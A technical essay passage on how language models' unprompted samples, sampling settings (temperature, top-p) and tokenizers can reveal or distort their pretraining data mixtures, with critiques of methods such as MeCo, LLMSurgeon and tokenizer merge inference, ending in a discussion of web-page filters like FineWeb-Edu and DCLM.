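Developers can write the source at the top of each training document so that the model doesn't have to infer it from the text. If a label occurs with only one source, it identifies that source with certainty before the text begins. A person can then choose which source the model imitates by starting the prompt with that source's label.

CTRL, a 2019 language model, is the best-known early example. Its developers put control codes derived from features such as a page's domain or date in front of the training text, then used the same codes to steer what the model wrote, as Fan, Hashemi and colleagues recount in *Beyond URLs* (2025).

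*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduced MeCo, a method that labels training documents with their web addresses. For the first 90% of training, each document follows a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The loss covers only the document's own tokens, so the model learns to predict the text that follows an address but not the address itself. The last 10% of training uses plain documents. Without this phase, the model becomes too dependent on the labels. On one set of science questions, a model trained only with addresses scored 28.8% when given no address, compared with 42.7% for a standard model.

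A MeCo model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens matched the average benchmark score of a standard model trained on 240 billion. Its loss on plain text was no better than a standard model's after training on the same 160 billion tokens. Replacing the addresses with meaningless codes gave similar benefits, which suggests that the labels help mainly by marking which documents belong together.

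The addresses could also steer the model after training. On a test of common-sense questions with no examples in the prompt, the MeCo model scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% after the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also raised scores. No training document can have come from that site, so the model must have generalised from the words in the name. On a standard model, a set of such addresses raised the average benchmark score only from 55.7% to 55.8%. Starting with Wikipedia's address made the text of both models less toxic, and the effect was larger for the MeCo model. The standard model's training data presumably included enough addresses inside ordinary web pages for it to associate this one with encyclopedia text.

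Researchers have disagreed about which labels speed up training. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), models trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion, while quality scores and labels for topic and format gave no speed-up. Fan and colleagues then found that the effect depended on the level of detail. Quality scores rounded to three levels did not speed up training, but the same scores given to one decimal place worked about as well as addresses. Topic and format labels were better than addresses for steering what the model writes. A label like "recipe" adds little information beyond what the first line of a recipe would give the model, but it is convenient to type.

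Training with labels can make a model worse at continuing text when the prompt has no labels. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small transformers on artificial sequences from 32 grammars. Each grammar combined five two-way choices of rules, and labels revealed none, three or all five of the choices. The researchers hid the labels on half of the training sequences. They then gave each model the unlabeled start of a sequence and measured how often it completed the sequence grammatically.

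| Tokens in the prompt | Trained without labels | Labels for three choices | Labels for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

When models trained with three or five labels were given only five tokens, probes of their activations identified the grammar at about chance level. Their average loss on unlabelled text was still the same as that of the model trained without labels, so a developer who looked only at the loss would miss the problem. An unprompted sample begins with even less context, so it is a hard case for a model that relied on labels in training. A final phase of training on plain text, as in MeCo, should help, but Higuchi and colleagues did not test one.

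*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large model whose developers put a readable label before each training example, giving its content type (such as code, book, paper or web), language, domain and source. The loss included the label's tokens at first, but the developers excluded them later in training. A model trained to predict these labels should start an unprompted sample by writing one. The first line would then show the choice of source, which other models make gradually over the first sentence.

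### Temperature and the most likely text

Everything so far assumes that the sampling program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Temperature T modifies them by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to one:

$$p_T(w) = \frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_v p(v)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose that three possible first tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the program squares them to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then divides each by their total, 0.46. The results are about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the most likely token gains probability and the other two lose it. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more equal.

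Because temperature acts on individual tokens, it can distort how often each source appears in the samples. Suppose 80% of documents are web pages, whose first words are spread evenly over 80 options that each open 1% of all documents, and the other 20% are code files that all start with "import". At temperature 1, one sample in five is code. At temperature 0.5, the 80 web words have a combined weight of 80 × 0.01² = 0.008, while "import" has a weight of 0.2² = 0.04, so code makes up 83% of samples. Under greedy decoding, every sample is code. Real sources share many first words, so the effect would usually be smaller, but low temperatures still favour sources with stereotyped openings over those with varied ones.

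The single most likely text can therefore be very unlike a typical sample. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100, so 100 flips will almost never all land heads. Similarly, the output of greedy decoding from the boundary token is poor evidence about the training mixture, because it is a single text built by choosing the most likely token at each step.

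Greedy decoding may not find the most likely text. Suppose a model starts with "A" 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among ten continuations, so each complete text has a probability of 6%. The other 40% of the time, it starts with "B" and always continues the same way, so that text has a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding misses the "B" text because it picks "A", the more likely opening.

### Top-p truncation

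Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, removes unlikely tokens. At each step, the program sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches p, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and p = 0.9, the program keeps the first two, with new probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.33, and the third cannot be chosen at that step.

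Truncation helps because language models give some probability to nonsense, as LeBrun and colleagues found, and much of that probability is spread thinly over thousands of unlikely tokens. Truncation removes most of these tokens and keeps the common alternatives, so the text can stay varied while turning into nonsense less often.

Truncation also removes good text that happens to be rare. If a source's typical first tokens all fall in the bottom 10% of the probability, it disappears from unprompted samples, however well the model has learned it. The effect compounds over later steps. If truncation removed 10% of the probability at each of 100 steps, the surviving texts would have made up only 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the original distribution, about 1 part in 38,000. In practice the loss is smaller, because the model often puts nearly all the probability on one token, which leaves little to remove. Kwon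 and Zou sampled at temperature 1, and Gao and colleagues measured toxicity at temperature 0.7, both with p = 0.9. These settings are common, but they don't produce samples from the model's own distribution.

### How errors build up and end in loops

Small errors become likely over a long text. If a model goes wrong with probability ε at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one error in m steps is

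$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Falck and colleagues use this expression to explain why they kept their samples short. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one bad token is about 10% after 100 tokens, 63% after 1,000 and 98% after 4,096, the maximum length in Kwon and Zou's experiments. One bad token doesn't necessarily ruin a text, but the model conditions on it as it does on every other token. A stray line of code in a news story raises the probability that the document is a programming tutorial, so the model may continue it as one.

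Repetition is the most visible way for this to end. Kwon and Zou define degenerate text as a phrase of at least ten characters that repeats at least five times in a row and takes up at least 5% of the output. In their samples, which came from post-trained models running without a chat template, more than 96% of these repetitions continued to the length limit. They take the term from a 2019 paper by Ari Holtzman and colleagues, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, which also introduced top-p sampling. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 fell into loops when a program searched for the text the model rated most likely, and that a phrase usually became more probable each time it was repeated.

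The posterior can explain that feedback. Some real documents do repeat themselves, such as song lyrics, server logs and pages with the same link under every item. Suppose one document in 10,000 is of this kind and repeats its current phrase with probability 0.95, while any other document does so with probability 0.01. Each repetition then multiplies the odds that the document is repetitive by 95. The chance of a first repetition is about 1%. If the phrase keeps repeating, the chance of another rises to 2% for the second, 46% for the third and 94% for the fourth. The jump at the third occurs because two repetitions, even accidental ones, raise the probability that the document is repetitive to about 47%.

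Later work on transformer internals found a mechanism that fits this account, called induction heads. These components, which many models develop, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. They help predict names and technical terms, which recur in ordinary text, and each time a phrase is repeated, they have another earlier copy to match.

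The sampling settings determine whether the model can escape the loop. Once the loop's next token has a probability above 0.9, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 discards every alternative, so the repetition is certain to continue. This probably accounts for much of the 96% that Kwon and Zou observed. Low temperatures have a similar effect because they raise a probability of 0.95 to very close to 1. In the example, sampling at temperature 1 without truncation leaves a 5% chance of escape at each repetition, so half of the loops would end within about 14 more repetitions. Real loops are probably harder to escape, since the probability of another repetition can keep rising well past 95%.

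## How accurately samples reveal the training mixture

If unprompted text follows the training mixture, researchers should be able to estimate an undisclosed mixture from a model's output. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists this "inverse data mixing" among the field's exploratory directions. Tests on models with published mixtures show that samples give a fair estimate of the shares of the largest sources, usually web pages and code, but are much less reliable for small sources and for sources that resemble each other. On ordinary web-heavy models, the most developed method scores about the same on average as a fixed guess that 80% of the data came from the web.

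### Sampling, classifying and counting

The basic procedure is to generate several thousand texts from the boundary token at temperature 1, use a classifier to assign each text to one of a fixed list of sources, and count the texts assigned to each source.

If a source's true share is p, an estimate from N samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). For a 20% source and 5,000 samples, that is about 0.6 percentage points. A source that supplies one document in 400 would appear about 12 times, give or take three or four, so the estimate of its share could easily be off by a quarter of its true value. More samples reduce this error, but they don't correct a classifier's systematic mistakes.

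Liu and colleagues followed this procedure for *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*. Llama 2 wrote an item of celebrity news, OPT-6.7B a Reddit thread about getting a dog, and Pythia-410M a patent for treating waste from power stations. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each text was coherent, whether it contained program code, whether it was web content, and whether it was an academic paper or a patent. Any remaining text was classed as books, reference works or specialised datasets.

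To check the classifier, one of the researchers labelled 300 documents from three training corpora by hand. The classifier's labels matched the hand labels on 85.8% of the 258 documents that remained after the incoherent and unclear ones were removed.

The order of the questions favours the web over books. The web question comes first, covers anything that might be a web article, and lists an author's name as a sign of web content. A title page with the novelist's name could therefore count as a web page. The coherence question can also distort the shares, because it removes more of the samples from sources that the model writes badly.

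### Correlations across three corpora

Liu and colleagues checked the method on models trained on three open corpora. They ran the same classifier on 5,000 real documents from each corpus, then compared each source's share of those documents with its share of the models' samples.

| Source | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 0.917 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| Reference | 0.832 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Academic | 0.824 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
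| Code | 0.679 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Books | 0.374 | 0.050 |

Using the same classifier on the corpus and the samples is a good design, since a bias towards the web affects both. It also means that both are counted in documents rather than tokens.

The p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. They match what the standard formula gives for a correlation across about 28 models, but those models share three corpora: the Pile, the SmolLM corpus and RefinedWeb. There are therefore only three true web shares to match, and two models trained on the Pile are two measurements of the same mixture. With three independent points, a correlation of 0.917 would have a p-value of about 0.26. Even a crude method should also be able to tell RefinedWeb from the Pile, because RefinedWeb consists entirely of web pages, while the Pile combines web pages with papers, code, court documents and much else.

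A high correlation doesn't show that the shares in the samples match the shares in the corpus. If every model wrote code exactly half as often as its corpus contained it, the correlation would still be 1.

The estimates were least accurate for books, probably because books make up few of the documents and because the classifier labels doubtful cases as web text. Finer features of style also carried over less well than the web share. The correlation was 0.690 for conjunction frequency and 0.214 for text length, although Liu and colleagues capped the samples at 2,048 characters, which left little room for differences in length. They wanted the shares as a rough input for predicting benchmark scores, and the method seems adequate for that. The validation doesn't show how many percentage points an estimate is likely to be off.

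### Two models with known mixtures

*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) compared the estimated share of each source with its known share. The paper used SlimPajama, an open corpus with seven sources: books, GitHub code, Wikipedia, arXiv papers, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, Common Crawl, and C4, an older filtered version of Common Crawl. SlimPajama's developers had released two models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 330 billion tokens. One was trained on all seven sources and the other only on books, code, Wikipedia and Common Crawl.

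Mansour and Heckel trained a small transformer to classify text by source, generated 2,048 texts from each model, and counted how many the classifier assigned to each source. These estimates were close to the true proportions for most sources. The classifier's main error was labelling some text in the style of Common Crawl as C4.

When applied to the model trained on four sources, the seven-source classifier correctly labeled almost none of the samples as arXiv or Stack Exchange, but it again wrongly labeled some as C4. So the method can show that a distinctive source was absent or nearly absent from the mixture, but it can't do this for a source that closely resembles one in the mixture.

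Each sample began with one random token instead of the boundary token, which may have helped the estimates match the published proportions. Unless the training software put a boundary token at the front of every window, a sample that begins with an ordinary token resembles a training window that starts partway through a document, so each source should appear in the samples in proportion to its share of training tokens. Starting from the boundary token would probably have produced fewer books, because books make up a smaller share of documents than of tokens.

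### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, added a correction for classifier errors. Let $f(x)_j$ be the probability that the classifier gives to source *j* for a text *x*. The researchers run the classifier on real documents whose source they know, and average its output for each source:

$$C_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_i}\big[f(x)_j\big]$$

The table of these averages, C, is called a confusion matrix. Row *i* contains the averages for documents from source *i*. For a perfect classifier, C would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

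They then run the classifier on N samples from the model under study and average the results:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x_n)$$

If the model writes text from source *i* with probability $\pi_i$, the expected average for source *j* is $\sum_i \pi_i C_{ij}$. In matrix form, $\bar p \approx C^\top \pi$. The estimate is the set of shares that comes closest to reproducing the observed average:

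$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \big\|C^\top\pi - \bar p\big\|_2^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \pi_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i \pi_i = 1$$

The constraints matter because simply inverting the matrix can produce negative shares.

Suppose there are two sources, web pages and books, and the classifier gives real web pages a 90% probability of being web on average, and real books 30%. If the average web probability over the samples is 78%, then 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.78, where π is the true web share of the samples, so π is 80%.

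The correction relies on what Luo and colleagues call the label-shift assumption, that the classifier labels text generated in the style of a source the same way it labels real text from that source. An experiment by Mansour and Heckel supports this assumption. They generated 8,192 texts from each of three models, each trained on a different filtered web dataset. A classifier trained on the real datasets identified the right one for 89.15% of the generated texts, compared with 89.76% for real documents. People find these datasets hard to tell apart, and two machine-learning researchers reached only 63% accuracy on a similar task with two datasets. A model's output can therefore retain even subtle features of its training corpus.

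The method also assumes that the list of sources is complete. It counts text from an unlisted source toward the listed sources that the text most resembles, which raises the estimates for those sources.

### The Olmo 3 estimate

Luo and colleagues measure success by overlap accuracy, which is one minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares. It is 100% for a perfect estimate and 0% if the two mixtures have nothing in common. Before testing Olmo 3, they fixed all their choices on earlier Olmo models. These are the results, in percent:

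| Label | Published share | Estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 76.88 | 75.37 | 1.51 |
| GitHub | 7.06 | 12.38 | 5.32 |
| Wikipedia | 0.04 | 8.31 | 8.27 |
| Books | 12.60 | 3.44 | 9.16 |
| arXiv | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Stack Exchange | 2.60 | 0.40 | 2.20 |

The differences add up to 27.19 percentage points. Subtracting half of that, about 13.6, from 100 gives the published score of 86.41% to within rounding. The estimate for the web share is very close, but the one for Wikipedia is about 200 times too high.

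Olmo 3's main mixture has no category for ordinary books. The 12.60% listed under "Books" is close to the mixture's share of academic PDFs, and the 2.60% under "Stack Exchange" matches its share of mathematical web pages. Luo and colleagues seem to have assigned these sources to the nearest of their six labels. There is no particular reason to expect a classifier trained on real books to label an academic PDF as "Books", so some of the error may come from the labels rather than the samples.

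The estimates also fit Olmo 3's document shares better than its token shares. Academic PDFs make up 2.2% of its documents and code makes up 13.6%, close to the estimates of 3.44% for books and 12.38% for code. With the same labels, the estimates would score about 90.5% against the document shares. This is only one model, but the mixture argument predicts a difference in this direction.

### How a simple guess compares

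Web pages make up the bulk of most of these mixtures, so a high overlap score is easy to get. A guess of 100% web scores exactly the model's true web share. A slightly better guess is 80% web and 4% for each of the other five sources. The table compares both guesses with LLMSurgeon on the six general-purpose models, using the published mixtures.

| Model | "100% web" | "80% web, 4% each for the rest" | LLMSurgeon |
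|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 1B | 81.1 | 89.5 | 94.5 |
| Llama 1, 7B | 81.6 | 97.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama 1, 65B | 81.6 | 97.0 | 94.3 |
| Amber | 68.5 | 80.7 | 78.9 |
| Olmo 2 | 95.5 | 84.5 | 89.2 |
| Olmo 3 | 76.9 | 88.3 | 86.4 |
| Average | 80.9 | 89.5 | 89.7 |

The fixed guess beats LLMSurgeon on four of the six models, and their averages are nearly equal. The comparison is a little unfair to LLMSurgeon, because it is easier to choose 80% after seeing the answers. But anyone who had read a few papers about training corpora could have made a similar guess without generating any samples.

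Luo and colleagues chose weaker baselines, adapted from membership inference methods, which test whether a particular document was in the training data. For each source they took 5,000 documents, counted how many a method flagged as training data, and treated the counts as shares of the training mixture. On Llama 1 7B, most of these methods scored close to 35%, and guessing an equal share for all six sources would score 35.1%. On Amber, several scored within a tenth of a point of the 41.5% that an equal guess would score. The methods apparently flagged similar numbers of documents from every source, so beating them by 40 or 50 points is weak evidence of accuracy.

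The samples contain information about code that a fixed guess can't provide. The models' published code shares range from 2.1% for Olmo 2 to 23.3% for Amber. The estimates range from about 6% to 42% and put the models in almost the same order, although they are too high for every model except Olmo 1B. For arXiv and Stack Exchange, the estimates are mostly below 1% regardless of the true share. An auditor could use the method to notice that a model had trained on an unusual amount of code, but not to reliably distinguish a 1% share of scientific papers from a 3% share.

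The matrix correction adds little accuracy because the classifier seldom confuses categories such as code and encyclopedia articles. On the four general models where Luo and colleagues made the comparison, plain averages of the classifier's outputs score between 0.9 and 1.7 points lower than the corrected estimates.

### Similar sources and unusual mixtures

The correction should help most when the classifier often confuses sources, but it is also least stable then. Suppose two sources are so alike that the classifier gives texts from source A a 52% probability of being A, and texts from source B a 48% probability. The observed average is then 0.48 + 0.04π, where π is A's share. An error of one percentage point in this average changes the estimated share by 25 percentage points.

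When Luo and colleagues treated C4 and Common Crawl as separate sources, the score for Llama 1 7B fell from 95.14% to 42.42%, and the score for Olmo 1B fell from 94.46% to 19.52%. They conclude that the two sources have practically the same distribution, since C4 is a filtered part of Common Crawl, and they merge the two in their main results.

That explanation is probably too strong. Mansour and Heckel's classifier reached 98.25% accuracy on six sources that included C4 and Common Crawl. If those two had been indistinguishable, it could have scored at most about 83%. The classifier was trained on 160 million tokens per source, whereas Luo and colleagues used 5,000 documents per source. A better classifier can separate real documents from the two sources. Generated text seems to be harder, since Mansour and Heckel's SlimPajama estimates still mixed up the two sources.

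Accuracy also falls as the list of sources gets longer. On models trained on the Pile, with 17 sources, LLMSurgeon scores between 62% and 66%, while guessing equal shares would score 52%. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, it estimated Common Crawl at 49% of the corpus when the actual share was 34%, and full papers from PubMed Central at 5% when the actual share was 17%. It estimated research-grant abstracts at 7.5%, although they made up only 0.35%. Document length may explain part of this pattern, because papers are long and grant abstracts are short. But it can't explain why the estimate for PubMed abstracts, which are also short, was too low. The classifier may have misclassified some PubMed abstracts as grant abstracts.

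Luo and colleagues tried to estimate the shares of 87 programming languages in the training data of StarCoder, a code model. The score was 30.37%, and the estimates explained about 1% of the variation in the true shares. The method estimated Java's share at zero when it was actually 13%, and Python's at 27% when it was 9%. The average error was 1.8 percentage points, which is larger than the average share of 1.1%, though Luo and colleagues consider this error low and cite it as evidence that the method still filters out irrelevant languages.

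Mixtures that aren't mostly web text are a better test, because they can't be guessed from the mixtures of other models. Luo and colleagues trained three small GPT-2 models on seven sources, in proportions they chose.

| Mixture | LLMSurgeon | Guess of equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy (75% web) | 87.5 | 53.6 |
| Balanced (40% web, 20% books) | 75.6 | 82.9 |
| Book-heavy (70% books) | 50.2 | 44.3 |

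The method did worst on the book-heavy mixture, which an outsider would also have been least likely to guess. The paper attributes this result to overlap between the sources, which makes the equations harder to solve. Overlap can't be the whole explanation if the paper used the same confusion matrix for all three models. Another possible cause is that long books supply 70% of the tokens but a far smaller share of the documents, so the model would rarely start writing one.

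The method did better at detecting one distinctive addition. The researchers trained more GPT-2 models with 5%, 10% or 20% of the training tokens replaced by toxic text. The estimated toxic shares were 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. All three are too high, the first by more than half, but they rise with the true share. Comparing versions of one model may therefore work better than estimating a single mixture from scratch.

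### The prompt and the last stage of training

The estimates also depend on the prompts used to generate the samples. Luo and colleagues used neutral prompts for their main results and compared them with five other styles. For Olmo 1B, neutral prompts scored 94.46%, while expository prompts, which ask for explanation, scored 22.71%. For Amber, neutral prompts scored 78.87% and conversational prompts 92.35%. Neutral prompts were the most dependable overall, but the researchers could tell this only because they knew the true mixtures, which someone studying a closed model would not know.

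Samples also reflect the most recent training data more than the rest. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, studied Comma, a model trained for 2 trillion tokens on English text, and a version trained on another 30 billion tokens, two-thirds of them from a Danish corpus. Danish made up only about 1% of the second model's total training data, but the text it generated without a prompt was mostly Danish. An estimate based on those samples would describe the last 30 billion tokens much better than the first 2 trillion.

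Copied training text can also make samples misleading. In the same study, Barmina and colleagues searched the full training corpora for passages from the models' output. In three of four combinations of model and corpus, unprompted samples reproduced at least roughly as much training text as continuations of real training documents did. Most of the copied material was duplicated licences, code and templates. They sampled at temperature 0.7, which favours stereotyped openings, and a classifier would probably count many licence notices as code. Code could therefore seem more common than it was in the corpus.

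Post-training also distorts what samples reveal about the pretraining mixture. Kwon and Zou found that 27.1% of GPT-OSS's output from neutral prompts was about programming and 24.6% was mathematical, while Llama's most frequent category was literature, at 9.1%. These models had been through post-training, so we can't conclude from these figures that half of GPT-OSS's pretraining corpus was code and mathematics. Luo and colleagues likewise warn that post-training can make samples unrepresentative of the mixture.

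### Estimating shares from the loss

Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, proposed using the model's loss to get from sample shares to training shares. Their first proposition is a formula for the probability $\gamma_i$ that a generated text belongs to source *i*, whose documents have the distribution $D_i$:

$$\gamma_i = \exp\!\big(-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D_i}[\mathrm{Loss}(y)]\big)$$

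The plan is to measure $\gamma_i$ by classifying samples, convert it to a loss with this formula, and then solve for the training mixture using a data mixing law, an equation that relates the loss on each source to the mixture.

The formula is wrong because it confuses the probability of one document with the probability of a whole source. Suppose a source has 1,000 equally likely documents and a perfect model writes a document from it 20% of the time. Each document then has a probability of 0.0002 and a loss of −ln 0.0002, so the formula gives 0.0002 instead of 0.2. It would be right only if the source contained a single document. The gap is much larger for real documents, since a text of 1,000 tokens with a loss of 2.5 per token has a total loss of 2,500, and exp(−2,500) is about 10⁻¹⁰⁸⁶.

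Using the average loss per token gives less absurd numbers, but they still don't measure a dataset's share of the training mixture. The exponential of this average loss is called perplexity, so the formula becomes one divided by the perplexity. Mansour and Heckel trained seven small models, each on a single web dataset. On unseen text from their own training datasets, the models had perplexities between 23.7 and 35.1. The formula would give shares between 2.8% and 4.2%, but the correct share is 100% for all seven.

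The formula also fails to distinguish a source the model trained on from one it didn't. The model trained only on C4 had a perplexity of 30.5 on C4 and 31.4 on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, so the formula gives estimated shares of 3.3% and 3.2%. Both datasets come from Common Crawl and may share some pages, but that could hardly make their shares equal. Loss depends on how predictable a text is, as well as on how much similar text the model has seen.

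Liang and colleagues generated 100,000 texts from MAP-NEO 7B, starting from its beginning token at temperature 1, and classified them by source. They had no mixing law for this model, so they used the classified shares directly as the estimate and didn't test the formula. The estimates were accurate only for Common Crawl and code, the two largest parts of the mixture. With that many samples, the standard error is below 0.2 percentage points for any source, so chance can't explain the other errors.

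Their classifier was a little over 90% accurate, which is too inaccurate to measure small sources well. If web pages make up 80% of the samples and the classifier labels 1% of them as books, that error adds 0.8 points to the estimate for books. If the true share of books were 0.5%, the estimate would be more than twice that.

### Reading the mixture from a tokenizer

A tokenizer can reveal a mixture without any samples. Many tokenizer files list, in order, the token pairs that byte-pair encoding merged. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) realised that each merge limits the possible proportions of each kind of text in the tokenizer's training data.

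They take sample text from each source, apply the first *t* − 1 merges, and count the pairs that remain. Let $c^{(t)}_{i,p}$ be the count of pair *p* in source *i*, with equal amounts of text from every source, and let $m^{(t)}$ be the pair that the tokenizer merged next. That pair must have been the most frequent one in the real mixture, so

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,m^{(t)}} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,p} \quad\text{for every other pair } p$$

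Here $\alpha_i$ is the source's share of the text by size.

Suppose a tokenizer was trained on English and Python, with English making up a share α of the text. Per thousand characters, pair A occurs 10 times in English and 2 times in Python, pair B occurs 4 and 12 times, and pair D occurs 7 times and once. If the tokenizer merged A before B, then 10α + 2(1 − α) ≥ 4α + 12(1 − α), so English made up at least 62.5% of the text. If it then merged B before D, and the first merge left those counts unchanged, English made up at most 78.6%. Thousands of merges narrow the range much further. The sample text is never exactly the text the developers used, so some inequalities will conflict. Hayase and colleagues allow small violations and use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the shares that need the smallest total violation.

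The method was accurate in controlled tests. For each kind of mixture, the researchers trained 100 tokenizers, each on 10 gigabytes of text mixed in random proportions. With five natural languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. With five kinds of English-based text (web, books, Wikipedia, code and academic papers), it was about 1.4 points, compared with 20 points for random guessing. The error was larger for the English mixtures because different kinds of English share most of their vocabulary, so their pair counts differ less than those of separate languages.

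The estimates are less accurate when the researcher's sample text comes from a different source than the tokenizer's training data. For mixtures of ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7 when Hayase and colleagues counted pairs in Wikipedia articles but the tokenizers had been trained on web pages. An error of 1.7 points would still be small enough for many purposes.

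The method's estimates for commercial tokenizers were 62.6% code for GPT-3.5 and 39.0% non-English text for GPT-4o. Companies often publish tokenizers even for closed models so that customers can work out what a request will cost.

Inferring the mixture from a model's tokenizer can mislead, because the tokenizer's training text may not resemble the model's. Hayase and colleagues inferred 23.1% books and 11.3% web pages from the first Llama's tokenizer, but Meta had reported a pretraining mixture with 82% web pages. The researchers suggest that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture with more books. LLMSurgeon, which uses samples from the model instead, estimated the web share of Llama 1 7B almost exactly.

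Developers also reuse tokenizers. Several open models, including early Olmo models, use one trained on a version of the Pile. Hayase and colleagues estimate that the tokenizer's training text was 43.7% web and 26.3% books. The published mixture for Olmo 1B has 81.1% web and 0.2% books. The estimate may be accurate, but it describes a corpus that another team assembled for another model.

Companies could also stop publishing the order of the merges. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a tokenizer can process text without its merge list, and that the vocabulary alone is harder to exploit because it doesn't record the order. But the theory in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) predicts that someone who has the vocabulary gains little from the merge order when testing whether a particular dataset was in the tokenizer's training text. A company that published only the vocabulary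 would make its proportions harder to infer, but an outsider might still be able to tell that it had used a certain collection of books.

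## How filtering web pages changes what a model writes

Web pages are the largest source in most training mixtures, but only a small part of the crawled web reaches the model. The filters that select these pages also change the mix of subjects and page types. The formula for repeated sources also gives a category's new share, with the fraction of its documents that the filter keeps in place of the number of passes. Suppose encyclopedia-style articles make up 4% of web pages, and a filter keeps 40% of them but only 5% of everything else. Their share rises to 25%. By the mixture argument, a model trained on the filtered pages should start such an article in a quarter of its unprompted samples.

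### How FineWeb-Edu selects pages

Hugging Face built FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text, from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, using simple rules and deduplication to remove the worst pages. FineWeb-Edu is the part that a classifier rated as educational. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how the developers built that classifier.

The developers first had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. They told it in the prompt to add up points one at a time. The third point was for pages that suit educational use and introduce ideas from school curricula, and the fourth was for pages that resemble a textbook chapter or a tutorial. They aimed the prompt at grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that very technical pages, such as research paper abstracts, wouldn't get the highest scores.

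Running a 70-billion-parameter model on all of FineWeb would have cost too much. The developers instead fitted a small regression model to 410,000 of the scores, using an existing network to turn each page into a list of numbers. They rounded the predicted scores to whole numbers and kept every page that scored 3 or more. Scoring the full collection took 6,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s.

FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens, or 8.7% of the tokens in FineWeb. Mansour and Heckel measured a mean page length of 1,059 tokens in FineWeb-Edu and 700 in FineWeb. These figures imply that the filter kept about 5.7% of the pages.

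On the 50,000 pages held back for testing, the small model reached an F1 score of 82% at the threshold of 3. F1 combines precision, the fraction of pages the small model kept that Llama had scored at least 3, with recall, the fraction of pages Llama had scored at least 3 that the small model kept. If precision and recall were equal, Llama would have scored 18% of the kept pages below 3. The small model's network reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so a long page's score presumably depends on its opening, which is the part that matters most for text a language model writes without a prompt.

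### The DCLM filter

*DataComp-LM* (2024) introduced the other widely used filter, which needs no scoring prompt. Its developers trained a simple classifier to tell good examples from random web pages, using about 200,000 of each. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions with responses written mostly by GPT-4, and from popular posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The developers then kept the 10% of pages that looked most like the good examples.

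The choice of examples made a large difference. The developers trained 7-billion-parameter models on the selected pages and averaged their results on 22 tests, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. The average was 41.0 with the instructions and Reddit posts as good examples, 35.7 with Wikipedia articles, and 37.5 with a mix of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit.

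It would be natural to conclude that the filter finds web pages that read like GPT-4's answers, but this is only half right. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of good and ordinary documents gives a page *x* the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

which depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose one kind of page is twice as common as another among the good examples, but ten times as common on the web. The filter ranks it lower. A page can therefore earn a high score by being unlike the ordinary web, as well as by being like the examples.

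In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained 350-million-parameter models on web pages filtered with varying strictness, using several sets of good examples, including the DCLM combination. Stricter filtering generally improved answers to grade-school science questions. As filtering became stricter, the loss on the good examples usually fell at first and then rose. With two of the sets, the strictest filters made this loss higher than it was with no filtering. The researchers conclude that these filters help mainly by removing bad pages.

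### Filters also change topics and formats

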